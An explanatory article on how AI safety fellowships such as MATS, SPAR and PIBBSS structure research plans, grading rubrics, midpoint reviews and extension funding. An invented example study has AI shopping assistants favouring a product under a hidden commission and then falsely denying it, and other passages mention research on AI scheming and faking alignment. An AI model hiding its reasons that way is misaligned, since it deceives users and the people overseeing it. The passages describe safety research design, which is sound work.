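# Milestones, research plans and final deliverables in AI safety fellowships

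## What must fellows hand in, and when?

An AI safety fellowship is a short research post for people who want to help reduce the risks of advanced AI, many of whom are new to the field. Participants, called fellows, usually join as a cohort that starts and finishes on the same dates. Each fellow typically spends about three months on a project, alone or in a small team, guided by an experienced researcher called a mentor. The program sets dates along the way by which fellows must hand in or present work. Fellows shape their projects around those dates, and at some programs staff use what fellows hand in to decide who gets funding to continue.

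The programs differ in size and in whom they admit. MATS, a nonprofit that runs cohorts in Berkeley and London, reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 cohort, its largest to date. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is part-time and remote. It admits people ranging from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, and says that many of them have no research experience. PIBBSS (2026) is aimed at people who have or nearly have a doctorate, in fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and evolutionary biology, and takes about 20 at a time. Dovetail (2026) has four to six fellows and two leaders, who work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it models the world.

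Mentors give direction but not much time. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. SPAR asks its mentors for two to ten hours a week. Mentors' control over the research question also varies, even within one program. In a MATS stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and let fellows work out the tactics, whereas a biosecurity mentor in the same cohort lets fellows propose nearly anything the mentor agrees is useful and viable.

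Research managers are staff who do some of the work mentors have no time for. They help fellows plan and keep to schedule but do not direct the science. At MATS, they meet weekly with most fellows and mentors, track progress and step in when a project gets stuck. At Pivotal (2026), a nine-week fellowship in London, each fellow has a weekly session with a research manager to discuss project scope, obstacles and career plans.

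### What a fixed end date does to a project

In a three-month fellowship, fellows have at most a few hundred hours for all their work, including reading, choosing a question, learning new tools and writing up. At 40 hours a week, a ten-week MATS cohort comes to 400 hours and a twelve-week one to 480. A SPAR fellow who works 5 to 20 hours a week for about 13 weeks has about 65 to 260 hours. In some fields, the reading alone takes up most of the time. Dovetail, whose fellowship lasts ten weeks, estimates that people need about six weeks to get up to speed.

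A fellow who hits a dead end cannot count on getting another month, as someone in an ordinary research job can. Any extra week spent on one part of the project leaves a week less for the rest, so the fellow ends up asking a narrower question, running fewer experiments or making a more modest claim.

Programs make some of these cuts before the research begins. SPAR looks for projects that mentors can fit into three months at a fellow's weekly hours. LASR Labs, a London program that puts fellows into teams of three or four, has a "week 0" in which participants learn about and criticize a handful of candidate projects before stating their preferences. In the MATS stream led by researchers from the AI company Anthropic, fellows try out projects for about a week and start on an assigned one in week 2. LASR Labs points out that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much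 they matter. If so, fellows at these programs make one of their most important decisions when they know the least, in about a tenth of the time available.

### The vocabulary

A milestone is a dated requirement during the program, such as a plan, a report or a talk. A deliverable is what a fellow hands in or presents to meet it. People use the two words loosely, but a program can move a milestone by a week without changing the deliverable, or ask for a different deliverable on the same date.

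In a short research plan, the fellow explains what the project will study, why it matters and what they will produce by when. MATS (2025) also asks for a threat model (an account of how AI could cause serious harm) or risk factor, and a theory of change (the steps by which the project should make that harm less likely).

A midpoint review checks a project about halfway through and can lead it to continue, narrow, change direction or stop. A halfway deadline counts as a review only if somebody reads the document and the project can change as a result.

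A symposium is the closing event at which fellows present their work. SPAR holds its version online and calls it Demo Day.

The extension phase gives selected fellows more funded months to continue their research. At MATS it lasts 6 to 12 months and begins about two weeks after the main program. MATS (2026) reports that more than 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension get one. Pivotal offers up to six months for strong projects. Fellows have to earn the extra time through their work in the main program.

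### Three jobs for a milestone

Organizers set milestones for at least three reasons: to help the fellow think, to keep the work on schedule, and to give staff or funders something to judge. A single document can serve all three purposes, which is probably why program descriptions seldom separate them.

Milestones may help fellows think, because writing down a vague idea can expose problems that weeks of conversation did not. University programs for student researchers use written reports in much the same way. Caltech's *Interim Reports*, guidelines for summer research students, lists three purposes for the reports: to focus students on their goals and progress, to give student and mentor a basis for discussion, and to provide a framework for the final paper. It does not list grading as a purpose, though the mentor must approve each report.

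Reports can also help fellows keep to schedule, even if they learn nothing from writing them. SPAR requires regular written reports so that its fellows make steady progress. This makes sense for a remote program whose participants may have only an evening or two a week to spare, since it is easy to miss that a fellow has stopped working. Nora and Dusan (2024), who organized the 2023 PIBBSS fellowship, introduced project reports that year both to help fellows structure their work and to hold them accountable for it.

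Submitted work also helps staff choose which fellows receive limited extension money, and lets employers and funders see what a program has produced. In its summer 2025 round, MATS based extension decisions largely on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan, in which reviewers and fellows do not know each other's identity. SPAR's 2025 listing for prospective mentors, *Mentor*, justified mandatory midterm and final reports by the value of "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can see and judge.

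These purposes can conflict. When fellows write a plan to help them think, they should be frank about what they don't know and how the project might fail. If the plan also helps decide the next 6 to 12 months of funding, they have a reason to sound more certain. MATS used one document for both purposes, since fellows were to work from the plan for the rest of the program while reviewers scored it for the extension. Double-blind review keeps reputations out of the scoring but doesn't reduce the temptation to oversell. It is unclear how strong that temptation is. With four out of five applicants succeeding, fellows may not feel much pressure to exaggerate.

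### Six programs compared

The sixth program in the comparison is Anthropic's four-month fellowship. Anthropic reports that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and that fellows choose from projects its researchers pitch, then shape the projects with those researchers.

Each row of the table gives the round it covers, and entries from other rounds have their own dates. "Not stated" means the organizers do not mention the item in their public description of that round.

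| Program and round | Length | Early document | Midpoint check | Closing event | Required written output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks (12 in winter 2027) | Not stated | Research plan, due midway | Fellow Symposium | Research plan; no paper requirement stated |
| LASR Labs, January–April 2027 | 13 weeks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | A paper, submitted as a preprint or to a workshop or conference |
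| Anthropic Fellows Program, January 2027 | 4 months | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No rule stated; the aim is a public output, such as a paper |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months, part-time | Project proposal, by the mentor | No midterm stated (midterm report mandatory in 2025) | Demo Day | Regular written reports (final report mandatory in 2025) |
| PIBBSS, November 2026–February 2027 | About 3 months | Project proposal, developed during interviews | Not stated (a report in 2023) | Symposium | Not stated |
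| Dovetail, summer 2026 | 10 weeks | Project proposal, before any offer | Not stated, beyond regular check-ins | Not stated; a talk is optional | An end-of-term write-up of some kind |

An empty-looking row is weak evidence that a program has no such requirement. Organizers write these descriptions for applicants, who mostly want to know about mentors, money and dates, so they could easily leave out an internal deadline in week six. LASR Labs promises its teams support and management, so someone there probably looks at a draft before the end. MATS introduces its plan and symposium with the word "traditionally", which may leave room for exceptions.

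Who writes the early document also matters. At SPAR, the mentor writes it before any fellow has applied, so new fellows start with a scope the mentor has already chosen. Dovetail pays applicants £200 to write a proposal, which should take roughly 6 to 10 hours, and its leaders read it before deciding whether to make an offer. MATS fellows write their plan halfway through the program. By then many have long since settled on a topic, so the plan can be more useful for directing the remaining weeks than for choosing the question.

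The programs differ most in the last column. LASR Labs requires a paper, which it says distinguishes it from programs built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration. Anthropic does not require one, but over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship. MATS asks for a plan and a presentation. According to its description of the current round, PIBBSS asks only for a presentation.

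Of these fellowships, Dovetail's first, which began in late 2024, required the least. Its organizer held weekly group check-ins and encouraged fellows to write explanatory posts, but did not aim for papers, and Dovetail reported none after the first three months. Dovetail still thinks big results in its field take longer than ten weeks, but it has moved somewhat closer to the other fellowships and now considers it good practice for fellows to commit to a write-up.

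Programs that do not require papers still produce them. SPAR tells applicants that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints. Fellows in the Anthropic stream at MATS frequently receive funding and mentorship after the program to complete their projects, which usually result in a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. So a paper requirement may affect when fellows finish a paper more than whether they write one. A LASR Labs team has to submit within the program's 13 weeks, while a MATS fellow with an extension can take most of another year.

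The programs are also hard to compare because they differ in more than this requirement. If full-time means 40 hours a week, a LASR Labs team of three or four spends 1,440 to 1,920 hours on its paper over the twelve weeks after week 0, at least three times what one MATS fellow has for a whole project. If LASR Labs had a higher rate of finished papers, the extra people might explain it just as well as the requirement.

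Two questions about these requirements need evidence. The first is whether fixed deliverables lead fellows to finish more work than they would have without them. Counting papers gives only part of the answer, since a fellow who rightly abandons a bad idea in week five produces no paper from it. The second is whether deliverables steer fellows away from open-ended inquiry and toward results they can present by the closing date. Showing that fellows finish more work would not settle this, because they might do so by choosing projects that are easier to finish.

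## What does a research plan ask for, and how does it narrow a project?

The MATS research plan is the easiest of these documents to examine because the full assignment and marking scheme for the summer 2024 cohort are public (MATS, *Research Plan*, 2024). Fellows had to write roughly two to five pages, alone or as a team. MATS expected this to take 5 to 8 hours, at most 2% of a 400-hour fellowship.

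### What fellows had to write

The plan opens with a project description of at most 120 characters and an abstract of at most 1,000 characters (around 160 words). These limits keep the text short but don't narrow the research question. For example, "Understanding deception in language models" is only 42 characters long, but the topic is broad enough that a fellow could work on it for a whole career.

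Next, the fellow names a threat model or a risk factor. A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely, such as companies racing to release systems they haven't properly tested. MATS supplied a reading list for anyone who needed a starting point, including Joe Carlsmith's report on whether an AI might fake good behavior during training to gain power.

In the theory of change, fellows explain how the research could reduce the risk, how the project might fail, and why they chose it over others. Fellows often have to make their first cuts here. If the theory is that AI companies will run a new test before they release a model, an experiment that wouldn't improve the test doesn't belong in the plan, even if it's interesting.

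The fellow then outlines the research activities, including any experiments, and the planned output. A blog post or a symposium talk is enough. Finally, the fellow sketches what could follow after MATS if everything in the outline succeeds. This sketch helps narrow the project, because a fellow who is reluctant to drop a second experiment can move it there and stop setting aside time for it.

The MATS assignment left out some questions that would narrow a project more directly, though fellows could still address them. At AI Safety Camp, research leads propose projects and write plans before recruiting teams of about three to five people. The plan template prompts leads to say what is outside the project's scope and to describe its most and least ambitious versions. A lead who has described the least ambitious version knows what to fall back on if time runs short.

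The difference probably comes from the reader MATS had in mind. It modelled the plan on its idea of a good application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that many fellows relied on to pay for further research. Grantmakers need to know why the work matters and what their money would buy, and have less use for a list of things the applicant has decided not to do. MATS wanted every fellow to learn to make that case, even those who did not plan to apply for an extension, but it warned them not to let the plan get in the way of research.

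The plan seems to have worked reasonably well as practice for grant applications. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 69% of fellows began the program unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and that 82% were confident or very confident by the end. Thirty of the 42 fellows who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for extension money got it. The retrospective gives an updated research plan and the workshops around it much of the credit for making grant writing easier for fellows. However, *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same figures for the previous cohort, 70% and 80%, so any changes MATS made to the plan between the two cohorts can't have made much difference to fellows' confidence. Neither cohort had a comparison group, and people who spend eight to ten weeks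 among researchers and grantmakers might gain confidence without writing a plan.

### How graders award the 100 points

Under the 2024 rubric, the threat model is worth 20 points, the theory of change 40, and the planned activities and outputs 40.

For the threat model, graders check whether the fellow has explained the proposed work's importance (how much it could reduce the risk), tractability (how feasible that is) and neglectedness (how little others are doing about it).

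For the theory of change, they consider whether the path from research to reduced risk seems reasonable and whether the fellow has identified the assumptions it depends on. They also look for an analysis of how the project could fail, such as an experiment not working, or succeed but do harm, such as by producing a finding that would help someone misuse AI. The last criterion is reasoning transparency, which means setting out the argument so that a reader can follow it and see where the writer is unsure.

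The activities section follows a common management formula, SMART, whose letters usually stand for specific, measurable, attainable, realistic (or relevant) and time-bounded. MATS groups the five words into three tests:

- **Specific and measurable.** The fellow must name definite activities, such as training runs, proofs or interviews, along with the questions they should answer and the outputs they will lead to. The results also have to show whether the project succeeded. "Explore how models represent honesty" fails here, because no result would count as failure.
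- **Attainable and realistic.** Graders ask whether the fellow has enough time, mentorship and computing money. They may count the extension phase where that is appropriate.
- **Time-bounded.** The plan needs a tentative timeline, and graders also ask how it would change if the planned research were unsuccessful.

To answer that last question, a fellow has to decide in advance what would count as a dead end and when to stop. Without a date for that decision, it is easy to spend another week fixing an experiment that has already failed. The question also makes fellows somewhat less tempted to oversell, since they can earn points by admitting that the main idea might not work. MATS told them they could include unknowns and open questions, but it also told them to learn to describe their work persuasively to funders, which gave them some reason to oversell.

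Sixty of the rubric's 100 points depend on why the project matters and how it could help, so a plan with a perfect schedule but no convincing reason for the research would get about 40. Most of the questions are about whether the plan explains something rather than whether the explanation is correct, and none is directly about whether the experiment could support the conclusion the fellow hopes to draw. A plan for a badly designed experiment could therefore score highly, although mentors are better placed to judge the design.

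In summer 2023, one staff member and seven former fellows graded the plans, giving an average score of 74. Fellows tended to lose the most points on the threat model and theory of change, and did better on the research plan itself. In the winter cohort, ten former fellows graded the plans, and the median score was 76. The medians for the three sections were 15 out of 20, 32 out of 40 and 32 out of 40, so the theory of change was no longer weaker than the schedule.

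### Which projects suit the rubric

Projects that end in a count or a comparison can easily score well on activities. A fellow building a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, can say how many tasks it will contain, which models it will test and when each batch will be ready. Similarly, a policy fellow writing a memo can list the people to interview and set a date.

Mathematical work is harder to fit into a research plan. The rubric lists proofs among the acceptable activities, but nobody can promise to prove a theorem by 9 August. The University of Toronto's *Project Proposal* (2025), a guide for a computer science course, tells students to test their critical assumptions early, which for theoretical work means proving simpler versions of the theorem first. A MATS fellow could likewise promise to settle one special case by a certain date, and to look for a counterexample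 if the proof fails. That plan is specific and dated, though the fellow may learn little from the special case about the theorem they care about.

Some projects change too quickly for a research plan to stay accurate. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tries to explain the behavior of neural networks mathematically, hosts a stream in MATS's autumn 2026 cohort and expects most of its fellows to work on several projects, some of them under more than one mentor. In the same cohort, mentors studying physical defenses against engineered pathogens want people who are happy to change direction in response to findings. Fellows in either stream can still write a plan, but even a good one might be out of date in two weeks. In 2024, MATS accepted that work could deviate somewhat from the plan.

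Research with a long or uncertain path to practical use is harder to justify in the other two sections. A study of how neural networks learn might matter a great deal to safety, but the fellow has to guess who will use it and for what. Fellows in popular fields have a smaller problem, which is showing that their work is neglected. In winter 2023-24, 52% of the closing talks featured interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A fellow in that field could hardly call it neglected and would have to argue that one particular question is.

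### An invented example: deception in language models

The project, plan and scores in this example are invented, but the dates fit the summer 2024 calendar. A fellow wants to know when language models deceive people and how anyone could tell. The first draft of the plan is to read earlier work, try prompts on several models, look inside one model for signs of deception and write up whatever they find.

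The fellow first narrows the project to one kind of deception: false denials, in which a model gives a recommendation for one reason and then denies that the reason played any part. The new description reads: "Test how often AI shopping assistants deny that a hidden commission changed their recommendation." It is 97 characters long and, unlike the draft, specifies what the fellow will count.

The experiment uses 200 shopping requests, each with two products, one of which clearly suits the customer better. A model answers each request twice, once with instructions that mention the shop's commission on the worse product and once without that mention. The customer then asks whether anything besides their needs affected the advice. The fellow counts how often the model recommends the worse product only when the commission is mentioned, and in how many of those cases it denies any outside influence.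 Models' answers vary from one run to the next, so the fellow also counts switches in the opposite direction to estimate how many happen by chance.

The experiment will fail if the commission hardly ever changes the recommendation, because the model would have nothing to deny. So the fellow plans a pilot with 40 requests. If fewer than 8 of them produce a switch, the full set would probably produce fewer than 40 switches, and the estimated rate of denial could be off by 15 percentage points or more in either direction. In that case, the fellow will order the model to favor the worse product and measure only whether it hides the order. That question is less interesting, since following an order is different from giving in to an incentive, but the fellow can answer it with the same requests and code.

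The schedule is:

- **26 July:** finish the pilot and choose between the main experiment and the fallback.
- **9 August:** finish the full run on two models.
- **16 August:** have two people label the answers as denials or admissions, and draft a blog post.
- **23 August:** give the symposium talk.

The theory of change is that companies could run this test before releasing an assistant, and hold back or retrain one that hides its reasons. The fellow admits two weaknesses. A model might deny the influence because it has no accurate record of why it chose the product, so the fellow writes "false denials" instead of "lies". Also, a model hiding a commission may be weak evidence of whether a more capable one would hide something dangerous.

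A grader might score the two versions like this:

| Section | First draft | Revised plan | Why the score changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model (20) | 9 | 14 | Names a risk, that AI systems hide their reasons from the people supervising them; still vague about earlier work |
| Theory of change (40) | 14 | 28 | Says who would use the test and admits the weak assumptions; the step from shopping to serious harm is still a long one |
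| Activities and outputs (40) | 6 | 35 | One experiment, something to count, a fallback and dates |
| Total | 29 | 77 | |

MATS doesn't say how to divide a section's points among its questions, so another grader could reach quite different totals. Given the rubric, though, most of the gain would probably still come from the activities section, which accounts for 29 of the 48 extra points here. The fellow raised the score by giving up most of the original question, including any search for signs of deception inside the model and any study of how models learn to deceive. The plan can list these ideas under later work. The revised plan is much more likely to produce an answer by 23 August, but that answer will matter less than a good answer to the original question would have.

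### Halfway through, with five weeks left

The ten-week research phase in 2024 ran from Monday 17 June to Friday 23 August. Fellows had to submit their plans on Friday 19 July, at the end of week five, which left them 200 hours at 40 hours a week. MATS's *Program Overview* (2024) describes this as about one month into the program, which is correct but makes it sound earlier than it was.

With 200 hours left, a fellow can drop one of two experiments, switch to a smaller model, set a date for giving up on an approach or decide to write a blog post instead of a paper. Starting again on a new topic is possible but difficult, because the fellow would have to do the reading, learn the tools and get results in half the usual time. The plan's goals also have to be modest enough to reach in five weeks. Fellows in the spring 2024 extension told MATS that in the ten-week main program they had only just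 built up momentum and were far from having publishable results.

MATS promised graders' feedback by the end of the summer program, so a comment on a weak experiment might arrive after the fellow had finished it. Any improvement during those five weeks had to come from writing the plan or from showing drafts to mentors, research managers and other fellows.

If fellows wrote the plan in week one, they could still change nearly everything, but they would be guessing at much of it. In the invented example, the fellow wouldn't know whether a commission changes a model's advice, or how long it takes to write 200 usable requests. According to MATS (2026), fellows typically spend the early weeks refining or rethinking their first idea, learning how their mentor likes to work and finding out what good progress looks like. Mentors can be unsure too. Two in the autumn 2026 cohort, who study whether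 AI systems scheme against their developers, told applicants they weren't sure exactly what the project would look like by September.

Some universities ask for detailed plans much earlier. The University of San Diego (2025) scores the timelines submitted by applicants to a ten-week summer research program, and gives top marks for realistic goals in every week. Students can show that they have thought about the work, but they can only guess what they will be doing in week eight. Wrong guesses matter less in Stanford University's *Project Proposal*, an assignment for a research course. Students estimate how long each deliverable will take, can revise the estimates with their mentors' approval, and are graded only on whether the proposal is complete.

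A fellowship could combine the two approaches by asking for an unscored page in week one and a fuller plan in week five. MATS may have moved in this direction. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (MATS, 2026) calls the plan the Scholar Research Plan for the winter 2024-25 and summer 2025 cohorts and the Final Research Plan for winter 2026. "Final" suggests that fellows wrote an earlier version, though the analysis doesn't mention one.

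The halfway deadline makes more sense given the funding schedule. The 2024 extension began on 9 September, about seven weeks after the plans were due, and fellows needed a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to take part. If they had written their plans in June, they would have had few early results to show a grantmaker, and waiting until late August would have left almost no time for a decision.

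### What depended on the plan

A good plan could help a fellow get into the extension phase, but how much it counted varied by cohort. MATS's *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023) told fellows that their closing talks, unlike their research plans, would not affect extension decisions. Both retrospectives confirm that plan grades were among the criteria. The table shows how MATS described its decisions over the next three years.

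| Cohort | Basis for extension decisions | Role of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Mentor endorsement, plan grade, independent funding | Counted directly |
| Winter 2023-24 | The same three criteria | Counted directly, at least in some cases |
| Summer 2024 | Mainly the mentor's assessment, plus a grant | Counted through the mentor and the grant application |
| Winter 2024-25 | Largely mentor endorsement and external funding | Not mentioned |
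| Summer 2025 | Largely mentor endorsement and double-blind review of the plan | Counted directly |
| Summer 2026 | Mentor endorsement and double-blind review of the milestones | Counted directly, possibly along with the closing poster |

The winter 2023-24 entry is uncertain because Rocket and colleagues list plan grades as a criterion but also say they informed decisions only "occasionally". MATS told summer 2024 fellows that the plan would not replace their mentor's evaluation, but that they should assume the mentor would read it and take it into account. *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, a slide deck from that year by MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, dates the mentors' reports to 23 August, five weeks after fellows wrote their plans, so mentors could see what had happened to the plans in that time.

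For the following winter, MATS (2024) listed only endorsements and outside funding as the main criteria. MATS (2025) announced that the plan's score would return in summer 2025 as part of a double-blind review. However, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) still told fellows to secure their own funding midway through the program, and said that MATS usually deferred to the mentor's judgment. By January 2026, MATS described the extension as fully funded.

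This shift in funding may explain why the plan became more important. In the earlier retrospectives, MATS valued outside grants partly because grantmakers assessed fellows' research independently. Once fellows no longer had to persuade a grantmaker, MATS needed another source of independent assessment, and reviewers who didn't know whose plan they were reading could provide it.

At the $7,680 monthly stipend MATS offers the winter 2027 cohort, an extension of 6 to 12 months is worth $46,080 to $92,160 to a fellow, not counting any money for computing. Most applicants get an extension, so the plan can only change the outcome for a minority of them. For that minority, the plan may matter more than its place behind the mentor's endorsement suggests. In summer 2023, mentors rated their enthusiasm for a fellow's continued research at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of fellows, but MATS accepted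 only 25 of the 33 who applied. If nearly everyone has a warm endorsement, staff need something else to tell applicants apart. Outside funding also counted, so it is unclear how much the plan grades affected the decisions.

According to Rocket and colleagues, some fellows neglected the research plan because they weren't applying for an extension or already had funding, so they had nothing to gain from the grade. Only 33 of the 60 fellows in summer 2023 applied for an extension. Rocket and colleagues also report that some mentors advised fellows to put their research first. This advice may have been right in some cases, since a fellow with a clear question and a working experiment has little to gain from another day on the threat model. But a fellow without a clear direction would have missed the only time MATS required a written explanation of the project's purpose.

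MATS's 2026 analysis found at most a weak link between plan scores and either mentors' evaluations or later publications, but it still recommended keeping the plan as a "forcing function" that makes fellows do thinking they might otherwise put off. If that is the plan's main value, MATS could follow Stanford's example and check only that it is complete. Fellows could then be more open about their doubts, though the experience of 2023 suggests that some would also put in less effort.

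## What can a midpoint review change?

The hypothetical study of AI shopping assistants could continue, narrow, change direction or stop after a midpoint review. Its pilot ends four weeks before the closing talk, so the fellow has time to act on the result.

If the hidden commission changes the model's advice in 12 of the 40 pilot requests, the project continues, because the fellow decided in advance that 8 would be enough. Without that number in the plan, a fellow who wanted to continue could treat almost any result as a reason to do so.

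Suppose instead that the pilot works, but usable requests take twice as long to write as the fellow expected. The fellow now has to cut part of the plan, and needs to know which parts the conclusion depends on. Dropping the second model would leave the estimate for the first just as precise, but halving the number of requests would widen that estimate's margin of error from about 13 percentage points to about 18.

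If only 3 requests produce a switch, the fellow moves to the fallback in the plan. The remaining 160 hours are enough for the fallback, but probably not for a new topic.

Stopping a project is probably the hardest choice. Another team might publish the same experiment with ten times as many requests, leaving little reason to finish. But the fellow still has a talk to give on 23 August and may be applying for an extension. They will be tempted to continue unless they have something else to work on, such as another fellow's project, and are assured that an honest account of why the first one ended will be acceptable.

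A midpoint review doesn't work if the fellow describes 3 switches out of 40 as "promising early signs". An earlier plan also helps. MATS fellows write their research plan around the midpoint, so a reader at that stage can judge the proposal but may have nothing to compare it with.

### Three reports at PIBBSS

PIBBSS ran its first fellowship in summer 2022, with 20 fellows over 12 weeks. In its retrospective, PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of them made interesting progress on promising research, but that fellows had written up too little of it for others to read by the end of the fellowship. It considered this one of the main areas for improvement, possibly the most important. It suspected that academic incentives were partly responsible, because fellows sometimes aimed for papers when a forum post would have been quicker.

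A commenter asked why the retrospective didn't link to the research. The organizers replied that some teams had submitted manuscripts, while others were waiting for the work to mature or considering whether publication could be harmful. Some projects were meant mainly to inform the mentor's research. So at least part of the problem in 2022 was that fellows hadn't published their work yet, not that they had done too little.

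In 2023, fellows submitted reports at the start, middle and end. The reports covered their research goal, plan, theory of change, progress and a pre-mortem, in which the fellow imagines that the project has failed and asks why. Because each report used the same headings, a reader can compare the middle one with the first. A fellow who wrote in June that the project might fail for lack of data can say at the end of July whether the data has arrived. Organizers gave feedback on reports in progress.

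Nora and Dusan, in *Retrospective*, credited the reports with increasing both the amount and the quality of the legible output fellows produced by the end. But the reports were only one of several changes:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Reporting | Weekly check-ins; progress talks at the second retreat | Reports at the start, middle and end | Structured reporting throughout |
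| Research experience | Graduate level or equivalent, with some exceptions | About 3 years more than in 2022, on average | More senior again |
| Shared office | Optional, in Prague | 6 weeks, in Prague | 3 months, in London |
| Closing symposium | No | Yes | Yes |
| Organizers' view of the output | Too little to read by the end | More and better | More of it ready to publish |

Three more years of research experience is a large difference in a group of doctoral students and postdocs. Someone who has already written several papers is more likely to finish another in three months, with or without a midpoint report.

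The residency could also explain some of the improvement. Fellows worked remotely for the first half of the 2023 program and together in Prague for the second, so the middle report came at about the time they moved into a shared office. One fellow did most of the writing for a paper of more than 70 pages during the six weeks in Prague, and gave the office much of the credit. Nora and Dusan say they, too, paid more attention to research output that year.

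PIBBSS kept structured reporting in 2024 and saw more publication-ready work than in 2023, which it attributed to the fellows' greater seniority. If seniority made that much difference in 2024, it could also account for much of the improvement in 2023, and the reports may have mattered less than that improvement suggests.

A narrower version of the organizers' claim is still plausible. They complained that fellows in 2022 wrote up their work too late, and a compulsory final report directly addresses that. PIBBSS also thought the less experienced fellows in 2022 would have benefited from more structure. It then became less likely to admit such people, so it may have introduced the reports just as the fellows who most needed them were becoming rarer. But the evidence that the reports improved the research itself is weak. PIBBSS published no count of finished work for 2022 to compare with the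 2023 project list, and the people who judged the change were the ones who had made it. Even in 2023, one fellow is listed as having submitted no written work.

It is also unclear whether the middle report led any fellows to change direction. Eleni Angelou, a 2023 fellow, ran experiments on how easily prompts could steer language models, and the work later developed into an overview of the problems in studying such models' behavior. A review could prompt this kind of change, but Nora and Dusan don't connect it to a report. They also don't count how many projects narrowed, changed direction or stopped at the midpoint, which would be better evidence of the middle report's effect than the number of papers at the end.

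### SPAR's midterm report

SPAR made its midterm and final reports mandatory to produce legible outputs, but left the poster session optional in spring 2025. A midterm report gives a fellow something to show for the first half, even if the second half goes badly. However, a fellow can write a legible report without anyone deciding whether the project should continue.

In spring 2024, SPAR's midterm report was due on 12 April and a separate feedback report by 15 April, which suggests that SPAR wanted some response to the midterm report. The final report was due on 31 May, seven weeks after the midterm report. At the 5 to 15 hours a week typical then, a fellow had 35 to 105 hours left. That is enough to narrow a project or finish a simpler version, but a fellow at the lower end could hardly start again.

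A written check may matter more at SPAR than at a full-time program because SPAR fellows can have little contact with their mentors. In 2024, SPAR's *Information on being a mentor* set a minimum of one hour a week for mentors, and SPAR told fellows to expect weekly or biweekly meetings. A fellow who met their mentor every two weeks would have six or seven conversations in a 13-week project. The midterm report might be the first time the mentor saw the whole project in one place.

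### One review or a meeting every week?

MATS relies more on frequent contact. It used to offer optional one-on-one sessions about planning and productivity, run by staff who didn't usually meet the mentors. In autumn 2023, it tried a mandatory weekly check-in with the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. A research manager asked each fellow about their progress, main bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for Perez, and summarized the answers in a weekly report. Perez found that these notes provided almost all the value of his own one-on-one check-ins, and wished they had started sooner.

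MATS adopted this model for the winter 2023-24 cohort and surveyed fellows at the end. According to Rocket and colleagues, the median fellow estimated that research management had helped them accomplish 10% more and gain 10 productive hours over the ten weeks. The averages were higher, at 14% and 21 hours, so some fellows must have reported much larger gains than most.

These figures are self-estimates. Fellows had to guess how the same ten weeks would have gone without the meetings, and there was no group without research managers to check the guesses against. The two medians are also hard to reconcile, because 10 extra hours in a 400-hour program is a gain of 2.5%, not 10%. Fellows could have accomplished 10% more if the meetings also improved how they used the rest of their time, but it seems just as likely that people can't estimate this sort of thing very well. The survey is decent evidence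 that fellows found the meetings useful, but it doesn't reliably measure how much more research they did.

Weekly meetings catch problems sooner than a midpoint review does. If an experiment fails at the end of week two and nobody discusses it until a review at the end of week five, the fellow could waste 120 hours. One MATS mentor said the research manager's meetings revealed small problems and dissatisfactions that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all.

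Weekly meetings deal with whatever is holding a project up, but a fellow can remove one bottleneck after another from a project that isn't worth finishing. Someone also has to ask whether the project as a whole still makes sense, and a midpoint review lets the mentor or another researcher do that. A research manager may not be the best judge. Among mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could use more research experience.

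Both depend on fellows admitting that something is wrong, and fellows have reasons not to tell their mentors. Rocket and colleagues explain that mentors evaluate fellows for progression within MATS and may also give their opinions to outside funders. Suppose a fellow's code has produced nothing usable for three weeks. If the fellow tells the mentor, the mentor may be able to fix it in an hour, but may also write a less enthusiastic endorsement. Even asking for extra meetings could make the fellow look less independent.

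Fellows may find it easier to discuss problems with a research manager, though not completely safe. One fellow said the main benefit of research management was having someone they could "safely talk with about various dilemmas and confusions". But MATS intended managers to pass information to mentors with the fellow's consent, and one mentor valued the arrangement as a check on anything the fellow hadn't said directly. A fellow who understands this may be careful with the manager too, and may be equally careful in a midpoint report if its readers also decide on funding.

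### Why halfway?

The best-known argument for scheduling a review at the midpoint comes from *Time and Transition in Work Teams* (1988), by the organizational researcher Connie Gersick. Gersick followed eight teams from six organizations through projects that lasted from seven days to six months. Three were groups of management students analyzing a business case. The others included a bank task force designing a new account and hospital administrators planning a retreat. Gersick observed every meeting, made transcripts and traced when each team adopted the ideas that shaped its final product.

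Each team studied settled on an approach in its first meeting and kept to it until about midway between that meeting and the deadline. It then finished or abandoned that approach and changed course, usually after new contact with people outside the team. This pattern contradicted the standard theory that teams develop gradually through a fixed series of stages.

The hospital administrators, for example, spent almost six of their twelve weeks trying to plan a retreat about trust that they would run themselves. At their midpoint meeting, they chose a different theme and decided to bring in a consultant. The new theme had come up at their first meeting, but it didn't fit the original idea and they had done nothing with it. Another team, deadlocked over how to reorganize a treatment facility, ended at its midpoint when the leader picked one of three plans and dissolved the group.

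Gersick argues that three conditions hold at the same time only around the middle of a project. Team members then know enough about the work to understand outside advice, have used enough time to feel they must get on with it, and still have enough time to change the product substantially. In the first half, the teams seemed not to register ideas that didn't fit their approach. In the second half, they carried out what they had decided at the midpoint. If fellows behave similarly, a mentor's doubts about a project's direction may have little effect in week three and come too late in week eight.

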